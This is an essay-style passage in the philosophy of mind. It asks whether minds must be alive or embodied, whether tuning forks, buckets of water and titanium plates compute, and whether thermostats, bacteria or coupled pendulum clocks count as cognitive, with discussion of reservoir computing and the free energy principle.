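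Other simulated agents depend more heavily on the world. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, by Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, studies agents that respond only to their present input. Stefano Nolfi had found that such an agent, in a simple model, could cope with situations that seem to require different responses to identical signals. The agent can move to a place where the signals differ, so that its position serves as a memory. A machine table for the agent alone would have only one internal state, while a table for the agent and its position would have many. A functionalist who described only the agent would miss the states that explain what it does.

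In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark doubts that agents like Beer's can tell us much about human knowledge. A child doing the same task in a video game may move the wrong way and know at once that it is a mistake. Beer's agent can't do this, because it has no judgement apart from its movement. Babies may already show a gap between judgement and movement in Piaget's task, since some look at B while reaching for A. Clark accepts that a person might spread a judgement over brain, body and world, for example by counting on their fingers, but he argues that we still need to distinguish what someone judges from everything else that affects what they do.

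### Does a mind have to be alive?

Beer's agent loses nothing if it misses a circle. Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, often think this is why such an agent doesn't have a mind. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch named the approach in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. Varela had earlier worked with Humberto Maturana on the idea that living things produce themselves. A cell's chemical reactions, for example, make the membrane that keeps those reactions together.

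The argument from life to mind has three steps:

1. A living thing has to keep producing itself or it will cease to exist.
2. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. Sugar is food for a bacterium because of what the bacterium needs.
3. To have a mind is, at bottom, to deal with a world in which things matter in this way.

For Beer's agent, by contrast, circles are good only because Beer chose to reward catching them.

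Enactivists disagree about what a mind requires. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a creature must not only produce itself but also notice when things are going badly and act before it dies. Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno argue in *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* that dynamical models explain how cognitive agents work but not what makes them cognitive. Their definition requires a system to maintain a network of patterns that connect sensing with moving, which a robot might conceivably do without a metabolism.

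If a mind needs a living body, the relative speeds of its processes are constrained, since a cell has to repair itself faster than it falls apart. But this constraint is another ratio, which would stay the same if repair and decay slowed down together. Some animals can also stop for far longer than a cooled surgical patient. In 2023 researchers reported reviving roundworms that had spent about 46,000 years frozen in Siberian permafrost. The worms need not have perceived anything while frozen. But if a roundworm has even a simple mind, that mind can apparently survive the pause, so requiring a mind to be alive doesn't rule out a gap of a century between two steps.

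Functionalists are most likely to resist the third step. They can agree that a mind needs something at stake but explain the stakes by what the system does. A robot that detects that its battery is low, gives up other goals and looks for a socket seems to treat electricity as something it needs. An enactivist will answer that the robot doesn't make its own parts, but it isn't obvious why that should matter. A patient whose kidneys have failed depends on a machine to clean their blood, and they have no less of a mind. The patient's cells still maintain themselves, so the example doesn't refute the enactivist, but it shows that a being can have a mind while a machine does some of the work of keeping it alive. The enactivist has to explain why a machine couldn't do all of that work.

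### Paralysis, dreams and a slow world

In 1947 Scott Smith, an anaesthetist, let colleagues paralyse him completely with a drug derived from curare while they kept him breathing artificially. He could not signal during the experiment, but he reported afterwards that he had been conscious throughout. Thinking and feeling therefore don't require a person to act from moment to moment, or to meet real-time constraints that require movement. But Smith was alive, could hear, and had spent a lifetime moving about, so enactivists can accept the result.

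Dreamers in REM sleep also sense little of their surroundings, and most of their muscles are almost paralysed. Some people know when they are dreaming and can signal with their eyes, which still move. In 2004, Daniel Erlacher and Michael Schredl used such signals to time what people did in their dreams. Counting took about as long as it did when they were awake, but squats took about 40 per cent longer. This may be because a dreamer has no real weight to lift and no real floor to push against. The dreamers still experienced doing squats, so the experience of an action doesn't need the world to set its exact speed.

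A functionalist can go further and imagine a world that slows down with the mind. Suppose a computer simulates a person, their body and the room they are in, and takes an hour to calculate each second. A simulated ball takes half an hour by our clocks to cross the room, and the person catches it. The person would have to match our speed only if someone outside tried to talk with them.

Beer's agent is already in a world like this. Fitzpatrick labels the time in his graphs as arbitrary, because the same computer calculates the agent and the falling object, and both would slow down together on a slower machine. The agent is an awkward example for enactivists because its body and surroundings are only numbers. If it really perceives circles, a simulated body is enough for perception and nothing has to be alive. Enactivists will probably say that it only models perception, which was van Gelder's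 view of simulations. In that case, they can still learn from it how a brain and a body might work together, but they can't use it as an example of a mind that extends into the world.

### What is the body needed for?

A body might be necessary for a mind to develop, to have thoughts about the world, or to think at all. The evidence is strongest for development. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked round a striped drum and pulled another along in a basket. Both saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked later put out their paws when someone carried them towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens from the baskets did neither until they had spent some time moving about freely, so seeing was not enough for them to learn to use their sight. But this is evidence about how kittens acquire an ability,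 and an exact duplicate of a trained kitten, built from scratch, would presumably have the ability without the training.

Thoughts about the world may require something that the duplicate lacks. Putnam argued, plausibly in Block's view, that someone can believe that water is wet only if they have the right causal connection to water. A double on a planet with a different but similar liquid would have beliefs about that liquid instead, even if their heads were organised in the same way. So functionalists who want to cover such beliefs have to specify inputs partly in terms of things in the outside world. But the causal connection doesn't have to be fast. Astronomers have beliefs about galaxies whose light took billions of years to reach us.

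If a brain lost its body an hour ago and surgeons kept it alive in a tank, it would still have grown up in a body and had plenty of contact with water. Smith's paralysis and the dreamers' squats suggest that it could keep thinking, at least for a while. Enactivists can agree, because the brain would still be alive. To test their claim about life, we would need something that seemed to think but wasn't alive, and enactivists and functionalists would disagree about whether it really thought.

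## Can a vibrating object compute?

The order-only view doesn't set any minimum complexity for a system that changes state. A struck tuning fork, a swinging pendulum and a ringing bell all change state over and over, with nothing at stake and hardly any surroundings to deal with. The motion of a tuning fork's prong obeys, to a good approximation,

m x″ + c x′ + k x = F(t)

where x is the prong's distance from its resting position, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The mass is m, the damping c measures how strongly friction and other losses slow the prong, and the stiffness k measures how strongly it springs back. F(t) is any outside force at time t. A bell or a metal plate vibrates in many patterns at once, and each pattern obeys an equation of this form if the vibrations are small.

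### The tuning fork and the pendulum

Once someone has struck the fork and left it alone, F is zero. If c² is less than 4mk, the prong swings back and forth:

x(t) = X e^(−t/τ) cos(ωt + φ), with τ = 2m/c and ω = √(k/m − 1/τ²)

X and φ depend on how hard the person struck the object and when, and τ is the time the swings take to shrink to about 37 per cent of their size.

Let the fork be in state A when x is positive and in state B when x is negative. A 440 Hz fork crosses the middle twice in each cycle, so it makes 880 transitions a second. A pendulum obeys the same equation for small swings, with gravity in place of the spring. If its period is two seconds, it makes one transition a second. Both go through ABABABA, the sequence Putnam found in his rock. On the order-only view, they run the same two-state machine, the fork 880 times as fast as the pendulum.

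The fork is a much better candidate for running this machine than the rock. However the prong gets to the A side, its stiffness drives it back across the middle to B, so the transitions meet the counterfactual condition as long as nothing else interferes. They do depend on one ratio, because the vibration must not die away too fast compared with the time the prong takes to swing. If c² is 4mk or more, as in a door with a strong closer, an object that we pull to one side and release returns to the middle and stops.

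But the machine does very little. It has no input, since nothing outside affects which state comes next, and no branching, since each state has only one successor. It also has no lasting memory, because being in state A doesn't record how often the fork has been there before. The Accutron wristwatch of 1960 kept time with a 360 Hz tuning fork, but it needed a tiny toothed wheel to count the vibrations, each of which pushed the wheel forward by one tooth.

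### What a push leaves behind

The fork gets an input if we go on tapping it. A short tap of strength J (the force multiplied by how long it lasts) suddenly changes the prong's velocity by J/m. If the fork starts at rest and the taps come at times t₁, t₂ and so on, its displacement is the sum of what they have left behind:

x(t) = Σ (Jᵢ / mω) e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ) sin(ω(t − tᵢ))

Suppose τ is two seconds. The vibration from a tap then falls to 37 per cent of its original size after two seconds and to 5 per cent after six. The fork makes 1,760 transitions in the first two seconds, while a pendulum with the same τ would make only two. The pendulum would need a τ of 1,760 seconds, about 29 minutes, to be an exact slow-motion version of the fork. The two-state table omits this difference because it contains only the sign of x.

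Engineers who compute with physical objects call such a trace fading memory. *Recent Advances in Physical Reservoir Computing* (2018) lists it as a requirement, since the object's state should depend on recent inputs but not on distant ones. *OpenPRC* (2026) describes Herbert Jaeger's way of measuring it. We feed in a series of inputs and try to reconstruct the input from one step ago, two steps ago and so on, using only a weighted sum of the object's present state variables. Each delay gets a score from 0 to 1, and the total is the memory capacity, which can't exceed the number of state variables. A single oscillator has two, displacement and velocity, so at best we could recover two past inputs perfectly, or more imperfectly. A plate that vibrates in many patterns can have a larger memory capacity.

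### Why a linear vibration can't compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A hallway light with a switch at each end works this way. No object that obeys the equation above can compute exclusive-or if we read the answer linearly, that is, by checking whether a weighted sum of measurements exceeds a threshold T.

Let the weighted sum be b when both inputs are 0, b + p when only the first is 1, and b + q when only the second is 1. In a linear system the effects of separate pushes add up, so the sum is b + p + q when both are 1. Exclusive-or requires

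b + p > T and b + q > T, so 2b + p + q > 2T

but also

b < T and b + p + q < T, so 2b + p + q < 2T

which is a contradiction. More measurements, more patterns of vibration or a longer wait won't help, because the effects still add up.

A nonlinear system can have an extra term that depends on both inputs together. For example, if the inputs are 0 or 1 and the result is

first + second − 2 × first × second

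it equals exclusive-or. A spring that stiffens as it stretches is nonlinear in this sense, because two pushes together don't move it by the sum of what each would do alone.

The nonlinear step can also come from the person who reads the result. Suppose we tap a resting fork at one, both or neither of two times a moment apart, always with the same strength and in the same direction. A listener then reports only whether the fork is ringing.

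| Taps | Second tap due half a period after the first | Second tap due a whole period after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Silent | Silent |
| First only | Rings | Rings |
| Second only | Rings | Rings |
| Both | Almost silent | Rings with about double the swing |

In the middle column, the second tap stops the prong as it swings back, so the answers match exclusive-or. In the last column, they match ordinary "or". The fork's motion is linear in both columns, but the listener's rule is nonlinear because a fork sounds the same whichever way it started to move.

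For the 440 Hz fork, half a period is 1.14 milliseconds. Two taps that far apart would act on the pendulum like a single push of double strength, so the pendulum would compute "or". It computes exclusive-or only if we wait a second between taps. So although the free fork and the free pendulum run the same machine at different speeds, once there is an input, slowing only the object can change which function it computes, and slowing the taps by the same factor restores the original function.

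### A bucket of water

A bucket of water was one of the first physical objects that researchers used in reservoir computing. As te Vrugt explains in *An introduction to reservoir computing* (2024), a complicated system called the reservoir does most of the computation, and researchers train only a single layer that reads its output. The reservoir was originally a network of artificial neurons with fixed random connections, which avoided the difficulty of training a network with feedback. But it can be anything that responds richly enough to its inputs.

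In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka published the bucket experiment, which Pierro, Heiney and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution*. Eight motors drove small masses that made waves in a bucket of water. A camera recorded the wave patterns, and a perceptron learned to label them. A perceptron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold.

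The first task was exclusive-or, which a perceptron can't do by itself. It succeeded with the water, although Fernando and Sojakka admitted that hundreds of extra measurements were far more than the task needed. The second task was to tell recordings of a person saying "zero" from recordings of the same person saying "one". The perceptron got about 99 per cent right with the water and about 75 per cent when it learned from the sound data directly. Both figures are for the recordings it had trained on, only 20 for each word. A perceptron with hundreds of adjustable weights can partly memorise so few examples, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do on new recordings.

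Fernando and Sojakka attributed the nonlinear computing to interference between waves. Interference alone can't be enough, because small waves on water add together, so the argument about exclusive-or applies to them as it does to the fork. The nonlinear step must have come from something else, such as larger waves, the way light passed through the rippled surface, or the filter that processed the images.

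Pierro and colleagues dealt with this directly in a simulation of shallow water. They used the Korteweg–de Vries equation,

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂ξ + λ ∂³u/∂ξ³ = 0

where u is the height of the water, ξ the position along the tank, and λ controls how waves of different lengths spread apart. The second term multiplies the height by the slope, so waves no longer just add up. They also sent a large solitary wave through the tank to make the input waves mix more strongly.

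The task was the reverse of exclusive-or, in which the answer is 1 when the inputs match. A program that imitated evolution searched for the best way to turn inputs into waves and the best moments to measure the water's height at a fixed point. Its settings separated the four cases much better than settings people had picked by hand. The water obeyed the same equation either way, so the improvement came entirely from how the program encoded the inputs and when it took the readings.

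### A metal plate and handwritten digits

The plate experiment used a more demanding task. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, set out to train physical objects in much the same way as artificial neural networks. One of the objects was a titanium plate 3.2 centimetres square and a millimetre thick, which they attached to the moving coil of a loudspeaker. The task was to recognise handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels:

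1. A computer turns the pixels into a series of 784 numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable factor and adds an adjustable constant.
2. The loudspeaker coil shakes the plate with forces that follow this series.
3. A microphone records the sound.
4. The computer rescales the recording with new factors and constants and sends it through the plate again. The plate vibrates three times in all before the computer reads off the digit.

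The plate never changes. In training, the computer compares the answer with the correct digit, uses a mathematical model of the plate to estimate how each factor and constant contributed to the error, and adjusts them slightly. But it always calculates the error from the real plate's output, so flaws in the model do less harm. This matters most for objects that are hard to model. In a test that used laser pulses in a crystal to recognise spoken vowels, the same method reached 93 per cent accuracy, while training in simulation alone reached about 40 per cent.

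With the plate, the system classified 87 per cent of new digits correctly. A circuit containing a transistor reached 93 per cent, and the laser system combined with ordinary digital processing reached 97 per cent. When Wright and colleagues removed the plate's contribution and trained only the rescaling, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten digits. Rescaling alone fails because it treats each number separately. The plate's vibration fades gradually after each push, so every moment of the recording combines the effects of many pixels.

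However, the plate supplies no nonlinearity. A preprint of the work, *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues 2021), describes the plate's response as "very linear", and a linear model predicted its output with a typical error of about 1 per cent. Three linear steps with rescaling between them amount to one linear step, so using the plate three times couldn't do anything that a single linear step can't. The plate's accuracy was close to that of a linear classifier on an ordinary computer. In a simulation, a network of nonlinear oscillators reached 99.1 per cent on the same digits.

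### How much does the object contribute?

We can estimate how much an object contributes to a computation by removing it and training what remains. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra (2026), in *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning*, did this for an earlier experiment in which a network of adjustable resistors seemed to learn to identify three species of iris from four measurements of each flower. The resistor network was linear, as networks of masses and springs are. A separate computer averaged the network's outputs for each species and assigned each new flower to the species with the nearest average. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra found that this procedure worked just as well on the raw measurements.

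| Object and task | Accuracy with the object | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Water, "zero" or "one" | About 99% (training recordings) | About 75% |
| Plate, handwritten digits | 87% | 10% |
| Linear network, irises (simulated) | 96% | 97% |

The resistor network could appear to learn even when its training increased its errors or didn't use its real output.

The last column depends heavily on what is kept when the object is removed. The bucket experiment kept a trained perceptron, and the iris test kept the comparison with averages. The plate experiment kept only the rescaling, which can't combine pixels, so the plate looks indispensable. Compared with a linear classifier on a computer, the plate would have seemed to add nothing. Both comparisons are fair, since the plate does combine the pixels and a computer could easily do the same.

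Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra also tried a task that no linear system can do well, sorting points by which of two concentric circles they lie on. Without a network, the readout got 53 per cent right, and the best linear network raised this to 61. Their simulated circuits with nonlinear parts got 99 or 100. They argue that nonlinearity isn't enough, because choosing one answer means strengthening one signal and weakening the others, and passive networks generally can't do either. A vibrating object can weaken a signal, as the two taps on the fork show, but it can't give out more energy than it has received.

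Physical networks of this kind are still at an early stage. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of the field, covers systems that use waves, mechanical deformation, electric charge and chemical reactions. In *Training of physical neural networks* (September 2025), Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues wrote that these networks were confined to small laboratory demonstrations. No method for training large physical networks had yet performed as well as the standard method for digital ones, though they thought much larger systems would probably be possible with enough research. Physical networks are appealing because they could save time and energy. An object can go through a complicated change much faster than a computer can simulate it. Wright and colleagues expected their own method to save time and energy only after training, since the training relies on a digital model.

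### When is an object computing?

A bucket whose waves sort spoken words behaves like any other bucket with motors attached. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, argue that it computes only when something uses it to find the result of an abstract calculation. They set four conditions:

- There is a well-tested theory of how the object behaves.
- There is a way to encode inputs in its physical state and decode outputs from it.
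- At least one physical process takes inputs to outputs.
- Encoding the inputs, letting the object run and decoding the result gives the same answer, closely enough, as doing the calculation in the abstract.

To add 01 and 10, for example, a computer sets certain voltages high and others low. The circuit changes them, and the computer translates the new voltages back into digits. If we trust the circuit, we don't have to work out for ourselves that the answer is 11.

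Something has to do the encoding and decoding, and Horsman and colleagues call it a computational entity. It need not be a person or be conscious, since one computer can use another. They insist that whether one is present is a matter of fact. For example, we can watch a student with a calculator and find out whether the student is entering a problem and using the answer.

By these standards, a fork that nobody is using computes nothing, even while it makes 880 transitions a second. The tapped fork computes exclusive-or if someone chooses the taps to represent the inputs and reads ringing or silence as the answer. The standards don't require a particular speed, but the encoding has to include the gap between the taps, and the listener has to decode the answer before the vibration dies away. Putnam's rock fails because he chose its computation after the rock had gone through its states. We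 can't use an object to find out anything new if we can decide what it calculated only after we know what it did.

The plate meets the conditions well as a device for combining numbers, because Wright and colleagues could predict its output to within about 1 per cent, but it gets 13 in every 100 images wrong when used to recognise digits. Horsman and colleagues also distinguish computing from engineering. While the training is still adjusting the factors and constants, the researchers are building a computer. They start to use it as one only when they trust it with images whose digits they don't already know.

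This account suits engineers, but a computational functionalist can't easily adopt it. Horsman and colleagues accept that if the user disappears before decoding the result, no computation takes place, even though the object behaves exactly the same. They compare this to a hieroglyphic inscription, which communicated nothing during the centuries when nobody could read it. If thinking were computing in this sense, a brain would think only while something used its results. One part of a brain might serve as the user of another, since the user can be a mechanism, but then we would have to say what makes one group of neurons the user and another the computer.

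On Chalmers's account of implementation, the free fork implements its two-state automaton whether or not anyone uses it, because its parts move in the right way and would have done so from other starting points. Functionalists who prefer his account have to accept that forks, pendulums and bells all implement computations, but they can point out that these computations are very simple.

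## What would make a vibrating object cognitive?

On Chalmers's account of implementation, a ringing bell runs a simple automaton. A functionalist who accepts this still has to decide whether that is enough to make the bell cognitive. Chalmers requires at least that a cognitive system could have followed a different path. This rules out a bell left to ring, but not a thermostat, which responds differently in cold and warm rooms.

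### Three beliefs about a room

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that thermostats have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which John Searle recalls asking McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was just right. Searle told the story as a joke, but McCarthy set out a serious argument for his view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979).

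McCarthy held that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Even if we have a program's complete code, we may be unable to observe its present state, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. If a booking program keeps selling seats on a cancelled flight, we can suppose that it falsely believes the flight is running and look for where the code stores that belief, which is quicker than tracing every step. McCarthy also ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so a thermostat could have beliefs without having beliefs about its beliefs.

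McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs is most useful for things we don't fully understand, and we understand thermostats very well. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that. We learn just as little about a bell by saying that it wants to be quiet.

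One problem with the criterion is that it might seem to imply that humans have beliefs only for observers of limited ability, since someone who could calculate the path of every particle in our bodies would have no use for our beliefs. Dennett answers that such an observer would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order the same shares by telephone or with a nod, and the market will respond in the same way, although the two movements have almost nothing physical in common. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make a prediction.

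Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns this thought into a stricter test, the unity condition. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so one mechanical explanation covers all the cases and talk of belief adds nothing. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different senses, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. The cases are alike in that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. The bell and the thermostat fail this test. A bacterium is a harder case, because most of its food-seeking depends on one well-understood chemical pathway.

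### Does the ringing stand for anything?

In 2001 the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued against the idea that a notebook could be part of someone's mind. They held that cognition requires states with underived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. A thought about milk has underived content, but the word "milk" on a shopping list means milk only because people use it that way. They also required the processes that use these states to be of the right kind, such as those psychologists find in human memory. Their criterion doesn't depend on whether beliefs are useful to an observer.

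The source of underived content is hard to identify. The philosopher Fred Dretske started from causation. A compass needle indicates magnetic north because of how north affects it, whether or not anyone reads it. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes Dretske as thinking that this kind of aboutness is a basic feature of the universe. But then a bell has it too, because the loudness of its ringing indicates how hard something struck it.

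Dretske therefore held that indication isn't enough for representation, because a representation must be able to be wrong. A bell's ring can't be wrong, because if a falling branch hits the bell, the sound indicates that blow as accurately as it would a hammer's. A thermostat's reading of the room can be wrong if someone puts a lamp beside it, but only because its owner wants it to track the room's temperature. On Dretske's view, a state acquires a function of its own when a creature learns to use that state because of what it indicates.

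The titanium plate that Wright and colleagues trained to sort handwritten digits is a hard case for this view. The computer adjusted how it drove the plate during training because some settings made the recordings better indicators of a digit. When the system takes a 4 for a 9, it makes a mistake. One could say its standard of correctness is the researchers', since they supplied the correct answers, but a teacher also supplies a child with correct answers, and we don't conclude that the child's thoughts about numbers are the teacher's. Adams and Aizawa could reply that the child had thoughts of its own before the lessons began. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the first of those thoughts got its content.

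The functionalism that Block describes covers only states that don't depend on a person's history, so if content depends on learning, this criterion adds to it. The criterion doesn't add a requirement about speed.

### How a bacterium finds sugar

Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken proposed in 2006 that the simplest cognition is sensorimotor coordination that helps an organism maintain itself. They share much with the enactivists, but their definition is more specific. They developed it by examining the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

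When *E. coli* runs out of glucose and finds lactose instead, it starts making the enzymes it needs to digest lactose. Van Duijn and colleagues don't count this as cognition, because the cell only adjusts its own chemistry. They do count its ability to swim towards sugar, because swimming changes the cell's relation to its surroundings. The cell swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, its chemistry compares the sugar concentration over the last second with that over the previous three or so. If the concentration has risen, the cell swims for longer before it tumbles.

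This makes timing matter. Collisions with water molecules turn a swimming *E. coli* by about 90° every ten seconds. Normally, it can finish a four-second comparison while still heading in roughly the same direction. If we slowed its chemistry and swimming a hundredfold, the comparison would take nearly seven minutes. By then the collisions would have turned the cell round many times, and the result would be no use for deciding which way to go. To restore the behaviour, we would have to slow the turning as well. So the system's speed must again be in the right ratio to the speed of its world, but here the requirement comes from the definition of cognition.

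A thermostat coordinates sensing and acting, but it fails this test because a warm room does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence. Bells, clocks and plates fail for the same reason. Like enactivism, the criterion has trouble explaining why a robot that finds its own electricity shouldn't count. Scott Smith's case is another problem for it as a general account of cognition, because he kept thinking while curare paralysed him, though he coordinated almost nothing. Van Duijn and colleagues can reply that they were describing the simplest form of cognition, from which thinking like Smith's later evolved.

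### Goals on a sliding scale

The biologist Michael Levin asks how well a system pursues goals and how far those goals extend in space and time. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether something is cognitive or not. He calls the reach of a system's goals its cognitive light cone. A bacterium's goals concern nearby sugar levels over a few seconds, while a person may work for decades to affect what happens on another continent after they are dead. Levin also arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. We have to rebuild a clock, but we can reset a thermostat, train a dog and reason with a person.

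Levin's best evidence comes from growing bodies. In 2012 his group reported on tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial parts were in the wrong places. Many of them still developed into frogs with largely normal faces, because the parts moved along unusual routes and stopped roughly where they belonged. This shows that tissue can reach the same result from starting points that rarely occur in nature. It makes the tissue cognitive only if we accept Levin's definition, because a good enough feedback process might do the same without any thought.

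The scale has no obvious bottom. A bell always returns to rest, however hard someone strikes it, and we could call rest its goal. In 1890 William James offered a useful test for such cases. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if we put a card in the way, they press against it for ever. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon finds a way round it. The bell is like the filings. A thermostat does slightly better, since it can hold a temperature when someone opens a window, but it has no other way to heat the room if the boiler fails.

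Levin's scale suits functionalists because it applies to cells, animals and machines alike. But if we measure the light cone in seconds, slowing a mind enlarges its light cone. Someone who plans a day ahead would plan 1,000 days ahead if we slowed them and their world a thousandfold, but their plans would be the same. It would be odd to rank them higher for that. A functionalist should therefore measure how far ahead a system plans relative to the pace of its own processes.

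### Two clocks on a beam

In 1665 Christiaan Huygens, the inventor of the pendulum clock, noticed that two of his clocks hanging from the same support always ended up swinging in exactly opposite directions. If he disturbed them, they returned to this pattern within about half an hour. Each clock affected the other by moving the support very slightly.

A simple model uses φ for how far the clocks are from swinging exactly opposite each other, and δ for the difference between their natural rates:

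dφ/dt = δ − K sin φ

K measures how strongly the two clocks affect each other, and δ is the difference between the rates at which they would run alone. If δ is smaller than K, the clocks settle at an angle φ from perfect opposition, where sin φ = δ/K, and then run at the same rate. If each pendulum takes two seconds to swing there and back, and K is 1/600 per second, a small disturbance shrinks to 37 per cent in ten minutes. With these values, clocks that would drift apart by five seconds a day if left alone settle about 6° from perfect opposition. Clocks that would drift apart by more than about 46 seconds a day, such as a minute, never settle.

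Nothing in this seems to need a mind, but some researchers describe the clocks as inferring each other's state. They base this on the free energy principle, a mathematical theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory treats anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as if it were drawing conclusions about them.

The theory relies on the idea of a Markov blanket. Suppose people in a row pass on a whispered message. Once we know what the fourth person said, knowing what the first person said doesn't help us guess what the fifth will hear. More generally, the Markov blanket of a variable is the set of other variables that, once known, make everything else irrelevant to predicting it. It consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use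 such a blanket to separate the inside of a system from the outside. They divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

Free energy, in this theory, is the sum of two quantities:

free energy = −log p(s) + D

Here p(s) is the probability of the sensory states s under a model of what the system should encounter, so the first term is large when the system encounters something improbable. The second term, D, measures how far the system's current estimate of the world outside it is from the best estimate it could make. The system can reduce D by changing its estimate, which the theory calls perception. It can reduce the first term by acting so that it encounters sensory states that are probable under the model.

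For Huygens's clocks, the beam acts as the blanket. Once the clocks are in step, A is on the left when B is on the right, so A's side gives us one bit of information about B's. If we clamp the beam, the clocks drift apart, and in the long run A's side gives us no information about B's. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that in this sense each pendulum is a model of the other and infers its state through the beam.

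This shows only that an observer could infer one clock's state from the other's. Two very accurate clocks in separate cities would also share a bit if someone started them together, although neither affects the other. The beam isn't a good blanket either. When the pendulums of identical clocks swing exactly opposite ways, their pushes on the beam cancel, and it hardly moves. We can't work out where either pendulum is from the beam alone, but if we then look at A, we know where B is. So although the clocks affect each other only through the beam, one clock still helps us predict the other even when we know the beam's state at that moment.

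### Mere and adaptive inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues don't think the clocks are autonomous. They call what the clocks do "mere" active inference, because a pendulum can only respond to what is pushing it now. Organisms perform "adaptive" active inference, estimating the results of possible actions and choosing the one likely to leave them with the least free energy. An animal that can't swim, for example, keeps away from a riverbank without first falling in. To do the same, a pendulum would have to jump from beam to beam in search of other pendulums.

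The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't separate living things from everything else. *E. coli* compares the present with the recent past, and nobody has shown that it compares possible futures. Some modern heating controllers compare possible futures by predicting a building's temperature under several heating schedules and choosing the cheapest one that keeps people comfortable. If adaptive inference is enough for cognition, the case for calling the controller cognitive is stronger than the case for the bacterium.

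In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object to treating the blanket as a real boundary. In statistics, where Judea Pearl introduced the term, a Markov blanket belongs to a diagram that a researcher draws. Friston and others treat it as part of the world, like the membrane of a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues compare this to confusing a map with the territory.

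One of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's spinal neurons make the leg kick when the brain sends a command or when a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. Because the command and the hammer both directly affect the spinal neurons, the hammer is by definition part of the command's Markov blanket, but no one would call it part of the patient's boundary. Friston's demonstration, a computer simulation of a "primordial soup" of particles, also depends on prior choices. He labelled the eight most closely connected particles as the inside and counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles affected one another in other ways too. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that blankets are useful in models but deny that the mathematics alone can show where an agent ends, so it can't show that a clock is an agent.

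Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, work through the same problem for Watt's governor, the device with swinging arms that keeps a steam engine's speed steady. They describe the governor as if it expected its arms to be at a certain angle, ψ₀, and acted to reduce any difference between that angle and the actual one, ψ. The resulting equation is

dω/dt = −(k sin ψ₀ / I) × (ψ − ψ₀)

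where ω is the engine's speed, I measures how hard its flywheel is to speed up or slow down, and k relates the angle of the arms to the engine's turning force. Engineers get the same equation from ordinary mechanics, for small changes near the steady speed.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Baltieri and colleagues chose the constants to produce it. They set the governor's supposed confidence in its observations equal to k/I, so that a heavier flywheel makes it less confident. They also point out that we could treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They did this to argue that the model, with its expectations and confidence, is a tool for the person studying the governor, and that it would be a mistake to look for it among the arms and weights. If almost anything fits such a description, the description can't tell us which things are cognitive.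 The blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* makes a similar complaint about thermostats. We can say that a thermostat predicts a constant temperature and that the heater makes the prediction come true, but it is easier to say that a metal coil bends and switches on the heater.

### Could it feel like something to be a bell?

None of these criteria is about experience, and a system could meet all of them without feeling anything. But two well-known proposals suggest that very simple objects might have some experience.

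In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers asked what it might be like to be a thermostat. He imagined moving down a scale from people to mice and on to much simpler systems. Experience presumably becomes simpler along the way, but he saw no obvious point at which it should vanish. A thermostat distinguishes three conditions, so he suggested that it might have three simple experiences, though not ones like our sensations of hot and cold. He connected this idea with a speculative principle that information has both a physical side and an experienced side.

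Chalmers offered no evidence that thermostats feel anything, and it is hard to think what evidence there could be, since mechanics already explains everything a thermostat does. The argument from the scale is also weak, because something can decline gradually and still reach zero. A dimmer switch has no obvious point at which the light should vanish, but turning it all the way down leaves the room dark. The proposal also does not follow from his principle that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences, because two identical thermostats would satisfy that principle even if neither had any experiences.

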